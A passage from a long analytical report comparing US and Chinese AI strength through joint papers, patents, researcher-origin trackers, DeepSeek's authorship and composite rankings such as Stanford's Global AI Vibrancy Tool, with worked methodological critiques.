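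Full counting credits both countries with all 141 joint papers. Splitting them evenly would take 70.5 credits from each country, equal to 1.3% of the conference's papers. The difference between their totals would stay the same, but the ratio would grow because the country with fewer papers would lose a larger share of its total. For example, if Chinese authors appear on 30 of a hundred papers, American authors on 12, and both on two, full counting gives a ratio of 2.5 to one. Splitting the joint papers gives 29 to 11, or about 2.6 to one.

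The effect should be larger among highly cited work. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues find in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint US-China papers have more impact, so these papers probably make up a larger share of a list like the top 100 than of AI papers in general.

Li and colleagues report that collaboration between the two countries made up 12.4% of international collaboration in 2020–24. This seems much higher than Knight's figure because it leaves out papers whose authors are all in one country. If about a third of papers at these conferences have authors in more than one country, 12.4% would correspond to roughly 4% of all papers, not far from Knight's result.

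The trend in US-Chinese collaboration is less clear. Joint AI papers quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, according to an earlier Stanford survey that Li and colleagues cite. Collaboration across all fields fell in 2021, but the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found no such fall in AI.

Gallo and colleagues compared the number of joint AI papers with the number that the countries' overall activity would predict. For each year they modelled random networks in which every country kept, on average, the same number of partners and collaborations. They then calculated

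z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

A score above 2 means that two countries collaborate clearly more than chance would predict. In 2017–21 the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the two had no such tie with each other. Their score fell between 2000 and 2021 even though the number of joint papers rose. The score can fall just because the number of papers grows, since a 10% shortfall is more significant in 10,000 papers than in 100. But when Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for variance, the divergence became stronger.

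For critical technologies as a group, the decline is also visible in the raw numbers. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* found that joint work peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study. ASPI also calculates collaboration intensity, which is

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

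where C is the weighted amount of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research output. Intensity can fall without anyone collaborating less. If two countries each publish 100,000 papers and share 10,000, the intensity is 10%. If one of them then quadruples its output while the joint work stays the same, the intensity drops to 5%. China's share of the research in ASPI's data tripled between 2005 and 2024, so the fall in intensity overstates how far scientists have withdrawn from working together.

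ASPI links the turning point to American policies such as the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that prosecuted academics for hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The timing fits, but the pandemic began a few months after the peak and also made it harder to start joint projects.

### What companies no longer publish

Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, yet they write few of the most-cited papers. Papers written entirely by company researchers made up 17 of the 100 most cited in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only seven in 2023 and six in 2024. Google had 20 papers on the list in 2022 and seven in 2024.

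In the Stanford HAI survey from 2025, papers written by companies and universities together fell from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. This doesn't support the explanation that company researchers had started to write with universities instead of on their own. Including papers by companies alone, the total fell from 54 to 32.

The evidence that companies publish fewer papers overall is weaker. In Stanford HAI's figures, industry's share of all AI papers rose from 7.1% in 2023 to 11.5% in 2024. But universities' share fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, which is too fast to be real, so the database had probably reclassified many institutions. Li and colleagues found that, at the leading conferences in 2020–24, the share of papers with company involvement rose quickly in computer vision and fell sharply in machine learning, to 11.4%. The rate of international collaboration in machine learning also collapsed.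 They attribute the drop in company involvement to companies building their own research teams, and the drop in collaboration to worsening relations between the United States and China. Missing addresses would produce both drops, and Knight's steady numbers for a machine learning conference make that explanation more likely.

The decline is clearest in how much companies reveal about their models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was among the most cited AI publications of 2023, although it left out the model's size and how OpenAI had built its training data. Several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now come without details of their size, training data or training time, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year, The Next Web reports.

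Leading Chinese labs have generally kept publishing, as DeepSeek did when it described R1's training in *Nature*. If an American lab and a Chinese lab discover the same training method but only the Chinese lab publishes it, a count of papers includes only the Chinese lab's work. Part of China's rise in the citation rankings could therefore come from greater openness rather than greater ability, and the counts cannot separate the two.

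Publication statistics also lag. The publication figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey end in 2024, so they don't cover the research behind models such as Kimi K3 or Claude Fable 5. They are a better guide to the size and quality of a country's academic research than to how its best companies compare with those elsewhere.

### Patents

China's share of AI patents grew from under 20% to 74% in about a decade, while America's fell from a peak of 42.8% in 2015 to 12.1%. In 2024 that meant about 98,000 patents for China and 16,000 for the United States.

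These are granted patents, meaning applications that a patent office has approved. The Next Web describes the older figure of 69.7% as patents that "Chinese entities filed", which is wrong in two ways. Filed applications are a larger group, since offices reject some and take years to decide on others. Stanford HAI also assigns each invention to the country whose office first granted a patent on it, regardless of who filed. When a Korean company applies in Beijing and Washington at the same time, its invention counts as Chinese if China's office approves it first.

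This rule can produce odd results for small countries. Luxembourg ranks second in the world for AI patents per person, with 12.3 per 100,000 inhabitants, behind South Korea and well ahead of the United States. That is only about 80 patents, and the inventors don't have to live there.

Incentives to file at home also differ. Chinese local governments long paid companies and universities for obtaining patents, whether or not the inventions were worth much, although Beijing told them to phase out these subsidies by 2025. American patent law treats algorithms as abstract ideas, which makes many AI methods difficult to patent. Georgetown University research cited by Voronoi, a website for data graphics, shows that a few companies, such as IBM, Microsoft and Google, account for much of American AI patenting, whereas Chinese patenting is spread across technology companies and government organisations.

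A patent protects an invention only where it has been granted, so a company that wants protection in ten markets has to pay for ten sets of applications. Few would do this for an invention they thought worthless, which makes patents in several countries a useful sign of expected value. Stanford HAI combines all the patents on one invention into a single family. This is a sensible way to count each invention once, but it gives an invention protected in ten countries the same weight as one protected only in China.

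Citations are the usual measure of a patent's influence. Stanford HAI contrasts the United States' 51.9% share of patent citations with its 12.1% share of patents, but the first figure covers 2010 to 2024 and the second covers only 2024. The United States had a much larger share of patents for most of that period, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. Its share of patents for 2010 to 2024 must have been between 12% and 43%.

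Patent citations also have a strong home bias, and citation practices differ between countries. American patent documents often cite Chinese patents, but the reverse is far less common. Some of America's lead may therefore reflect how much its applicants and examiners cite. Stanford HAI itself notes that researchers have questioned whether citations measure technological impact at all.

A fairer comparison allows for the age of the patents. To estimate the share that never receive a citation, Stanford HAI uses the Kaplan–Meier method, best known from medical studies of how long patients survive:

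S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

In each period, n is the number of uncited patents that are old enough to observe, and d is the number of those that get their first citation. Suppose 30 of 100 patents get their first citation in the first year. Twenty of the other 70 are too new to follow any further, and 10 of the remaining 50 get their first citation in the second year. The estimated share still uncited after two years is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The 20 newer patents drop out of the calculation after the first year instead of counting as uncited in the second, which matters for China because so many of its patents are recent.

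By this method, 19% of American patents remain uncited after about ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones, so the typical American patent seems to have more influence. But the gap in citation rates is much smaller than the gap in the number of patents. If the same rates applied to patents from 2024, about 55,000 of China's and 13,000 of America's would eventually receive at least one citation.

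## Researchers: where they come from and where they work

Talent trackers apply the origin rule to researchers by following the careers of authors at a leading conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), the newest tracker, found that 57% of top AI researchers took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. It also found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. China therefore leads by more than four to one under the origin rule but by only about 1.2 to one under the location rule.

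### How a talent tracker works

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, developed the usual method for tracking where AI researchers come from and where they work. It drew a random sample of papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and looked up each author's first degree, graduate study and current employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy for the country of origin. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, it recorded both where people worked and where their employers had their headquarters. A researcher in Tencent's American office is therefore recorded as working in the United States for a company based in China.

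The 2019 sample had 675 authors on 175 papers, and the 2022 sample had 867 authors on 186 papers. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points for both, which matches the number of papers and not the number of authors:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 186) ≈ 0.07

Putting 867 into the formula would give a margin of error of about three points, which is too small because co-authors often work in the same place and studied in the same country.

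The Carnegie Endowment repeated the study for the 2025 conference. Six months earlier, The Economist had applied MacroPolo's method to 600 of that conference's papers, chosen at random and written by almost 4,000 people.

| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 13% | 12% |
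| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 34% | 32% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

Most of the earlier figures come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 18% for American first degrees in 2022 comes from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Chance could easily explain the fall in the American share from 20% to 18%, but not the rise in the Chinese share from 29% to 47%.

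The Carnegie Endowment uses a different American figure for 2022. In its comparison, the US share of workplaces fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, while China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The American share therefore fell by either eight or 12 points, depending on the starting figure. The two starting figures may differ because one counts people by where they work and the other by where their employers have their headquarters.

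The sampling changed too. The new study traced 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors, according to 凤凰网. It used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission website (Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). A sample this large has very little random error, but it includes only people with complete histories, who may differ from the rest. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and is now outside the top three, behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. But Google is second in another count of the same conference, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If Google's staff fill in their histories less often than academics do, the new study understates the American share.

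The Economist's random sample also finds China ahead, by nearly as much. Its shares are lower for both countries, perhaps because it kept authors with unknown degrees in the total. If those authors made up a tenth of the sample, leaving them out would raise its shares from 51% to 57% and from 12% to 13%, the same as the Carnegie Endowment's figures. The Economist's shares for places of work probably count only the lead author of each paper, because the country totals in its chart add up to about 5,760, close to the number of papers.

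### Why China's share of workplaces rose

About half of the rise in China's share came from more authors having studied there, and half from more of those graduates staying to work. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, 46% of authors in 2022 had Chinese first degrees and 57% of those worked in China, so 26% of all authors had done both. In 2025, 57% had Chinese first degrees and 69% of those worked in China, or 39% of all authors. If the proportion staying had remained at its 2022 level of 57%, the 2025 result would have been 32%, about halfway between 26% and 39%.

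Hardly any of it came from foreigners moving to China. The same arithmetic implies that about 97% of authors working in China took their first degree there. Only about a third of those working in the United States took their first degree there, even though the country keeps 89% of its own graduates. Switching from the location rule to the origin rule therefore removes about two-thirds of America's researchers and almost none of China's.

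The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of researchers in the United States could grow even as the country's share fell. Scaling up the samples suggests that the number of authors working there rose by about half, from 5,800 to 8,800, while the number in China tripled from 3,400 to 10,400.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are almost certainly totals over whole careers, not one year's migration, because subtracting the people in the sample with American first degrees from those working in America gives about 2,180, close to the reported gain. Some of the researchers counted will have arrived decades ago. For every American graduate working in China, 30 Chinese graduates work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

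Outside the two leading countries, South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates and Europe 60%. India lost nearly all of its top researchers to other countries in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India.

The ranking also depends on how selective the sample is. For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo looked up all 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, a group it treats as roughly the top 2% of the field. In this group, 28% were of American origin and 26% of Chinese origin, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). In the wider sample for that year, China led by 47% to 18%. China's share of the top group had risen from about a tenth in 2019.

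Even the wider sample misses many of the engineers who build the best models. The Economist suggests that Chinese academics have a stronger incentive to publish at such conferences, because promotion often depends on it, while much of America's leading talent now works in labs that publish little. Both factors would raise China's share of authors even if the number and ability of its researchers stayed the same.

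### Who stayed and who returned

Each edition of the trackers covers a new group of authors, so the trackers don't show what happened to the previous group. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to MacroPolo's 2019 sample and found 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the underlying share who stay could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. That range includes the traditional long-term stay rate of about 90% for Chinese students who earned American doctorates.

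Of the 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. They stayed through a period when many had reasons to leave. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Travel was also difficult. In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China added its own restrictions a month later. By late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

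The Economist's figures seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both findings can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already established in America, while The Economist's 2025 group also includes younger people who went home soon after graduating and people who studied in other countries.

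Some of that rise may also come from people who stopped publishing. Suppose that of 100 Chinese researchers with foreign degrees, 80 work abroad and 20 have returned to China. If 30 of those abroad join secretive labs and stop publishing at conferences, the share of authors who have returned rises from 20% to 29%, even though nobody has moved between countries.

The number of people who return is also a poor measure of what they take with them, because a departure rate of 10% counts every author equally. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI. Another also founded a startup, two became leaders at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

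### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is a test of how far people trained in China can build leading models without experience abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers in the OpenAlex catalogue. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, added two more papers.

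| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (about 30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American experience had spent only a year in the United States. In the update, 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

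OpenAlex is an unreliable source for these percentages. It collects papers under an author's name, and many Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) found that OpenAlex often failed to separate people with identical names. One "Zhang Zhiguo" had three unrelated sets of institutions and was probably three people. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely former employers for people who build language models. The data also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States.

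The two rounds of the study are also inconsistent with each other. In the first, 31 people had written all five papers, and in the second, 31 had written all seven. These must be the same people, because anyone who wrote all seven also wrote the first five. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to ten. OpenAlex probably attached other people's work to their profiles, since it is unlikely that four of DeepSeek's longest-serving authors got their first foreign posts in those 14 months while still writing its papers.

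Such mistakes make the share who never left China look too small. They could also be why authors with American ties appear to be the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations, because merging two people's records adds both foreign institutions and citations. People who studied abroad without publishing there cause the opposite error, because OpenAlex has no record of their stay.

The Economist looked at degrees instead and found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had one from outside China. Zegart and Johnston's data list British and American affiliations for one contributor, Guo Daya. This may be another error, or Guo may have worked abroad without taking a degree there. The exact share with foreign experience is uncertain, but both methods suggest that a team with mostly Chinese training built a model close to the frontier.

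### One list of names under each rule

An author list gives little information about nationality. For example, OpenAI credited 483 people for GPT-5, and The Economist found that 15% of them had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

| How the 483 are counted | Result |
|---|---|
| By employer | All American |
| By place of work | Not published |
| By any Chinese degree | About 72 with one |
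| By first degree | At most about 72 Chinese |
| By citizenship | Unknown |

The fourth row is an upper limit because some of the 72 may have earned only a graduate degree in China. The count also leaves out people who grew up in China but earned all their degrees elsewhere. The other 411 are not necessarily American, since they could have studied anywhere else. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, so the Chinese share of GPT-5's researchers could be quite different. DeepSeek's lists also include people who aren't researchers. Its V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff.

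A leaked list of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence lab described half of them as from China. It is unclear whether "from China" referred to birth, education or citizenship, so comparing Meta's 50% with OpenAI's 15% would be a mistake.

Even when a researcher's biography is public, their origin can depend on whether it is defined by where they grew up or where they took their first degree. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, is Chinese by the first definition, having grown up in Sichuan, and American by the second, having studied at Princeton. Kaiming He took his first degree at Tsinghua and was working at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing when he and his colleagues published ResNet, the most cited research paper of this century according to *Nature*. At that time he was Chinese by location and origin, but American by the ownership of his laboratory. He now teaches at MIT and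 also works for Google DeepMind, so he counts as American by location, though still Chinese by origin.

Citizenship matters most for visas and security clearances, and it is the hardest to find out. MacroPolo's summary says that 42% of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, but its data record degrees, not citizenship. An Indian graduate who became an American citizen 20 years ago would still be counted as a foreign national. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) does use citizenship, and found that nearly half of those receiving AI-related doctorates in the United States were not US citizens. That figure covers new graduates, many of whom may later become citizens, so it is a poor guide to the citizenship of any laboratory's staff.

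### Fewer people moving to the United States

Stanford HAI's 2026 survey reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. For every 100 who moved in 2017, 11 moved in the latest year and about 55 in the year before.

Such a steep one-year fall calls for some caution. The data most likely come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI specialists and supplied data for the survey. Career databases usually record a move only when someone updates a profile or publishes from a new address, so the figure for the latest year tends to be too low. The notable model counts for 2024 rose after publication for a similar reason. Even if later updates doubled the latest year's figure, the fall since 2017 would still be 78%.

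BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) argues that new American visa restrictions cannot have started the decline, because flows of technology workers to the United States began to fall more than two years before the recent policy changes. It attributes the fall mainly to American technology companies hiring less and people moving less everywhere. The report relies partly on LinkedIn, which covers China poorly, so it may miss changes in the largest source of researchers. It came out in July 2025, too early to cover all of the latest drop.

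The 89% refers to arrivals, not to the number of researchers in the country. Lynch (2026) says in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford HAI's summary, that the United States still has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The sources probably count different people, since Stanford HAI includes developers and Digital Science's total includes many students. Students make up 47% of China's researchers and about 30% of those in the West. Without students, China would have about 2.8 times as many researchers as the United States, instead of 3.6 times as many.

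### Attraction or dependence

About two-thirds of the top researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad. This could show that America attracts the best people from around the world, or that its AI industry depends on a supply of foreign researchers that may stop. In a July 2026 commentary published on Huxiu, 席春迎 takes the first view, describing America's main strength as attracting talent and China's as training it.

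The evidence on retention supports this view for people who have already arrived. If 13% leave in six years, about 2.3% leave each year. At that rate, 79% of today's group would still be in the country after ten years. A sudden stop in arrivals would therefore do little damage to existing teams at first.

US institutions also depend on Chinese graduates, and losing them would first reduce the supply of doctoral students and new staff. Chinese graduates made up 38% of top researchers at US institutions in 2022, according to KrASIA. The Carnegie Endowment finds that their share rose by four points by 2025, while The Economist puts it at about 35%, the same as the share of American graduates. On either estimate, the United States would have trouble replacing them from its own universities, which produce only 13% of the conference's authors. There are already signs of trouble in graduate admissions.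 In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it about researchers' ties to China.

Damien Ma, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study with Binyi Yang, gives two reasons why China's home-trained researchers stay in the country. He says in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) that China now has a "formidable" AI industry with good jobs, and that American visa rules have made it harder to leave.

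The share of Chinese graduates working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic and new visa rules kept many people at home. It rose by another 12 points after that, even though China reopened its borders in 2023. This suggests that jobs in China attracted graduates who could have gone abroad. The evidence is limited, though, because many authors in 2025 had chosen their graduate schools while travel was still difficult, and American visas remained hard to get.

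Interviews support this. Researchers who had recently gone back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed long hours and fierce competition, although some still thought America had the better research environment. Such interviews would leave out people who wanted to leave but couldn't. Trackers cannot identify them either, because someone who has lost a visa, or whose employer forbids foreign travel, looks the same in the data as someone who is happy to stay.

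A researcher who has spent their whole career in China may still owe part of their training to other countries. The five returnees who became professors can teach what they learned in America to students who never leave, and OpenAlex would record those students as purely Chinese.

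## Rankings that combine many indicators into one score

Which country leads in AI, and by how much, depends on whether one counts chips, models, papers or researchers. A composite index rescales many such indicators, weights them and adds them into one score per country. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a widely cited example. In its 2025 edition the United States scored 78.60 out of 100, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*.

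### How Stanford builds its score

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe the method behind the previous edition. It covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The calculation first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

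score = (x − min) / (max − min) × 100

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the 36 countries. The tool takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillars.

Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights between 0 and 10, and the tool uses the median of their proposals. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. The other four pillars got 1 or 2 each.

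An indicator's share of the total score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. For notable AI models, that is 9/70 × 10/35, or 3.7%. The same calculation gives these shares for the 2023 scores, the latest in that edition:

| Indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Combined speed of the country's supercomputers | 6.3% |
| Number of supercomputers | 5.7% |
| Internet speed | 5.1% |
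| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |
| Gender balance among AI workers | 2.9% |

A country therefore gained more from having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, than from producing the largest number of notable models. The infrastructure shares are unusually high because 2023 data on semiconductor exports were missing, and the tool spread that indicator's weight over the rest of the pillar. The tool counts laws regardless of their content, so a law that restricts AI raises a country's score as much as one that promotes it.

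Fattorini and colleagues lowered the weights where the data were poor, so the weights don't purely reflect the team's view of what matters. They consider infrastructure critical but gave it a weight of only 6, partly because they had no figures on data centres. They gave zero weight to the share of a country's models that are open, because only 36% of the countries had data.

### Gaps in the data on China

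When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of the other countries. China lacked data on seven of the 42 indicators in 2023. One was semiconductor exports. The other six were probably job postings, which carry no weight, and the five indicators from LinkedIn, which covers China poorly. If so, about a tenth of China's score is based on other countries' medians, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the score.

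The supercomputer data more clearly understate China's position. They come from the Top500 list, which relies on owners to report their machines. Haag notes that China stopped reporting around 2023. The two supercomputer indicators made up 12% of the total score that year.

### What one very high value does

Private AI investment in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had close to nothing, the United States would score 100 under the formula and China about 12. By 2025, the American total was 23 times the Chinese one, so China would score only about 4. Its score would have fallen by almost two-thirds even though its investment rose by 60%.

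Smaller countries' scores are even closer to zero. On the 2025 figures, Britain would score 2.1, France 1.5 and Japan 0.4, although Britain attracted more than five times as much investment as Japan.

Index makers can avoid this by taking logarithms first, so that each doubling adds the same number of points. If the lowest country had $100 million, China would then score 61 and Britain 51. The ordinary scale seems better for judging who can pay for the most chips, since a dollar buys the same amount whichever country spends it. The logarithmic scale is more useful for comparing countries far behind the leader.

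### Changing the order

These choices can determine which country ranks first. The example below applies the formula to three of the tool's indicators: private investment in 2025, notable models in 2025 and patents in 2024. It again assumes that the lowest country's figure for each is near zero.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 100 | 4 |
| Notable models | 100 | 60 |
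| Patents granted | 16 | 100 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 72 | 55 |
| **Average without investment** | 58 | 80 |
| **Equal weights, investment on a logarithmic scale** | 72 | 74 |

There is a good argument for leaving out investment, because the private figures probably understate China's spending. To find where the order changes, let *v* be the weight on investment and split the rest equally between models and patents. The countries tie when

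100*v* + 58(1 − *v*) = 4*v* + 80(1 − *v*)

which gives *v* ≈ 0.19. The United States leads if investment counts for more than about 19% of the score, and China leads if it counts for less.

The US lead in the full index is much harder to overturn by changing the weights. Fattorini and colleagues also publish three sub-indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. The United States came first in all three for 2023, so no weighting of the three would put China ahead. China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States that year. But for the two countries to tie, patents would have to make up about a third of the total score instead of 3%, with every other weight shrinking in proportion.

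Further down the table, the scores are very close. Germany was eighth with 18.49 points and Japan ninth with 18.47. In Haag's table, only 1.6 points separate Canada in 14th place from Italy in 22nd, little more than a third of the points a country gets for having an AI strategy.

Fattorini and colleagues write that the tool applies "thorough robustness checks" but report no results from them. They warn that small changes in weights can move countries in the middle of the table. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares only how index makers choose, group and weight their indicators, and does not test any results.

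Stanford HAI defends its ranking mainly by pointing out that anyone can see the weights and change them. Vanessa Parli, its director of research, says in *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that no other national AI index allows this. Its *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page says the default weights are the team's own assessment and invites users to substitute theirs.

The sliders are an advantage over an index with hidden weights, but they don't change the rescaling formula, the filled-in medians or the rules that assign things to countries. Most people also learn about the index from a headline, which gives the default score.

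### Leaders per head

The tool can also divide its figures by population. For 2023 this put Luxembourg first with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. China was not in the top ten.

Luxembourg does well even without the adjustment. It scored 26.25 in the ordinary version of the economic sub-index, just behind China's 27.09, although many Chinese city districts have more people. Several indicators in this sub-index are already rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills and the net arrival of AI workers per 10,000 members. China's scores for these were probably filled in with a median, so the near tie is weak evidence about either country.

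### The 2025 edition

Stanford released the next edition on November 24, 2025. It extends the data through 2024 and uses fewer indicators, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025). AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the number of indicators fell from 42 to 23 and the number of pillars from eight to seven, with education, workforce and diversity merged into a new talent pillar.

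| | 2024 edition (2023 data) | 2025 edition (2024 data) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 | 78.60 |
| China | 40.17 | 36.95 |
| India | 25.54 | 21.59 |

The two columns use different indicators, so the apparent growth in the American lead over China, from 30 points to 42, may not be real. A fair comparison would take both years from the new edition, which also covers earlier years.

India rose from fourth to third between the editions while its score fell by four points. AI Spectrum India reports a bigger climb, from seventh to third. The seventh place probably comes from recalculating the earlier year with the new indicators. If so, the redesign alone lowered India's rank for that year by three places, and the later climb partly reversed that drop.

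Stanford HAI said in April that it would update the tool by the end of 2026. No new edition appears to have come out by early December.

### Several attribution rules in one score

The formula adds together indicators that use different rules to assign things to countries. Supercomputers and LinkedIn members count toward the country where they are located. Investment counts toward the country of the company that receives it, papers toward the countries of their authors' institutions, and notable models mostly toward the country where the developer is headquartered.

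A foreign-owned laboratory can therefore raise two countries' scores. Google DeepMind's models count mainly as American, but its London staff add to Britain's paper count and concentration of AI talent. Fattorini and colleagues list Google among America's strengths and DeepMind among Britain's.

By contrast, if an American company runs a supercomputer in Ireland and reports it to the Top500, the computing power counts towards Ireland's score. The United States gains only indirectly, for instance when the company trains a notable model on the machine.

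Takeovers produce the oddest results, because the tool counts money spent on buying an AI startup as investment received by the startup's country. Under this rule, Meta's purchase of Manus would raise Singapore's score just as control of the company passed to California.

A combined score that credits Britain with DeepMind's work can be used to measure how much AI activity takes place in Britain, because the work happens there. It is less suitable for comparing the power of governments or companies, because it mixes things a country controls with things it only hosts.

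### Why other rankings disagree

Haag compared China's place in four indices for the Federal Reserve and found that it ranged from just below the United States to below most advanced economies. Besides Stanford's, the four were the Global Innovation Index from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. (Haag's table dates the Stanford scores to 2025, but they match the 2023 data.)

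Three more rankings widen the range:

- Tortoise Media's Global AI Index covers investment, innovation and implementation. It combines a country's total capacity with its capacity relative to population and economy, as SecurityInformed (2024) explains.
- A Chinese state research institute publishes an AI innovation index with Peking University. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that it uses 41 indicators for 46 countries.
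- An opinion article, Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), ranks countries by how far AI has moved into factories, ports, power systems and other parts of the economy.

| Ranking | What it sets out to measure | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 | AI activity in a country | 1st | 2nd |
| Chinese institute, 2026 | AI innovation | 1st | 2nd |
| Tortoise, 2025 | AI capacity, total and relative to size | 1st | 2nd |
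| WIPO, 2024 | Innovation of every kind | 3rd | 11th |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | Governments' readiness to use AI in public services | 1st | 23rd |
| IMF, 2023 | Readiness to adopt AI | 3rd | 30th |
| FNTV, 2026 | AI at work in the economy | 10th | 1st |

Size explains much of the pattern. China ranks second wherever totals carry a lot of weight, because it has so many researchers, companies and machines. The IMF's index measures conditions such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation, where a large population brings no advantage. China scored 0.64 and the United States 0.77, and Italy was the only G7 country that scored lower than China. A country can have the world's second-largest AI industry while many of its regions and firms are poorly prepared to use AI.

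According to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, Singapore comes third in Tortoise's 2025 index, ahead of Britain, South Korea and France, because Tortoise mixes totals with relative measures. Singapore was tenth in Stanford's ordinary ranking for 2023 but second in its per-head ranking.

China rose from 23rd place in Oxford Insights' government AI readiness index in 2024 to sixth in 2025. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China's score rose only from 72.01 to 75.55. The new score would have placed China 13th at best in 2024, when Japan was 12th with 75.75. Oxford Insights rebuilt the index between the two editions, and the 2025 version uses 69 indicators in six pillars. Most of China's rise therefore probably comes from the new method, which must have lowered several other countries' scores.

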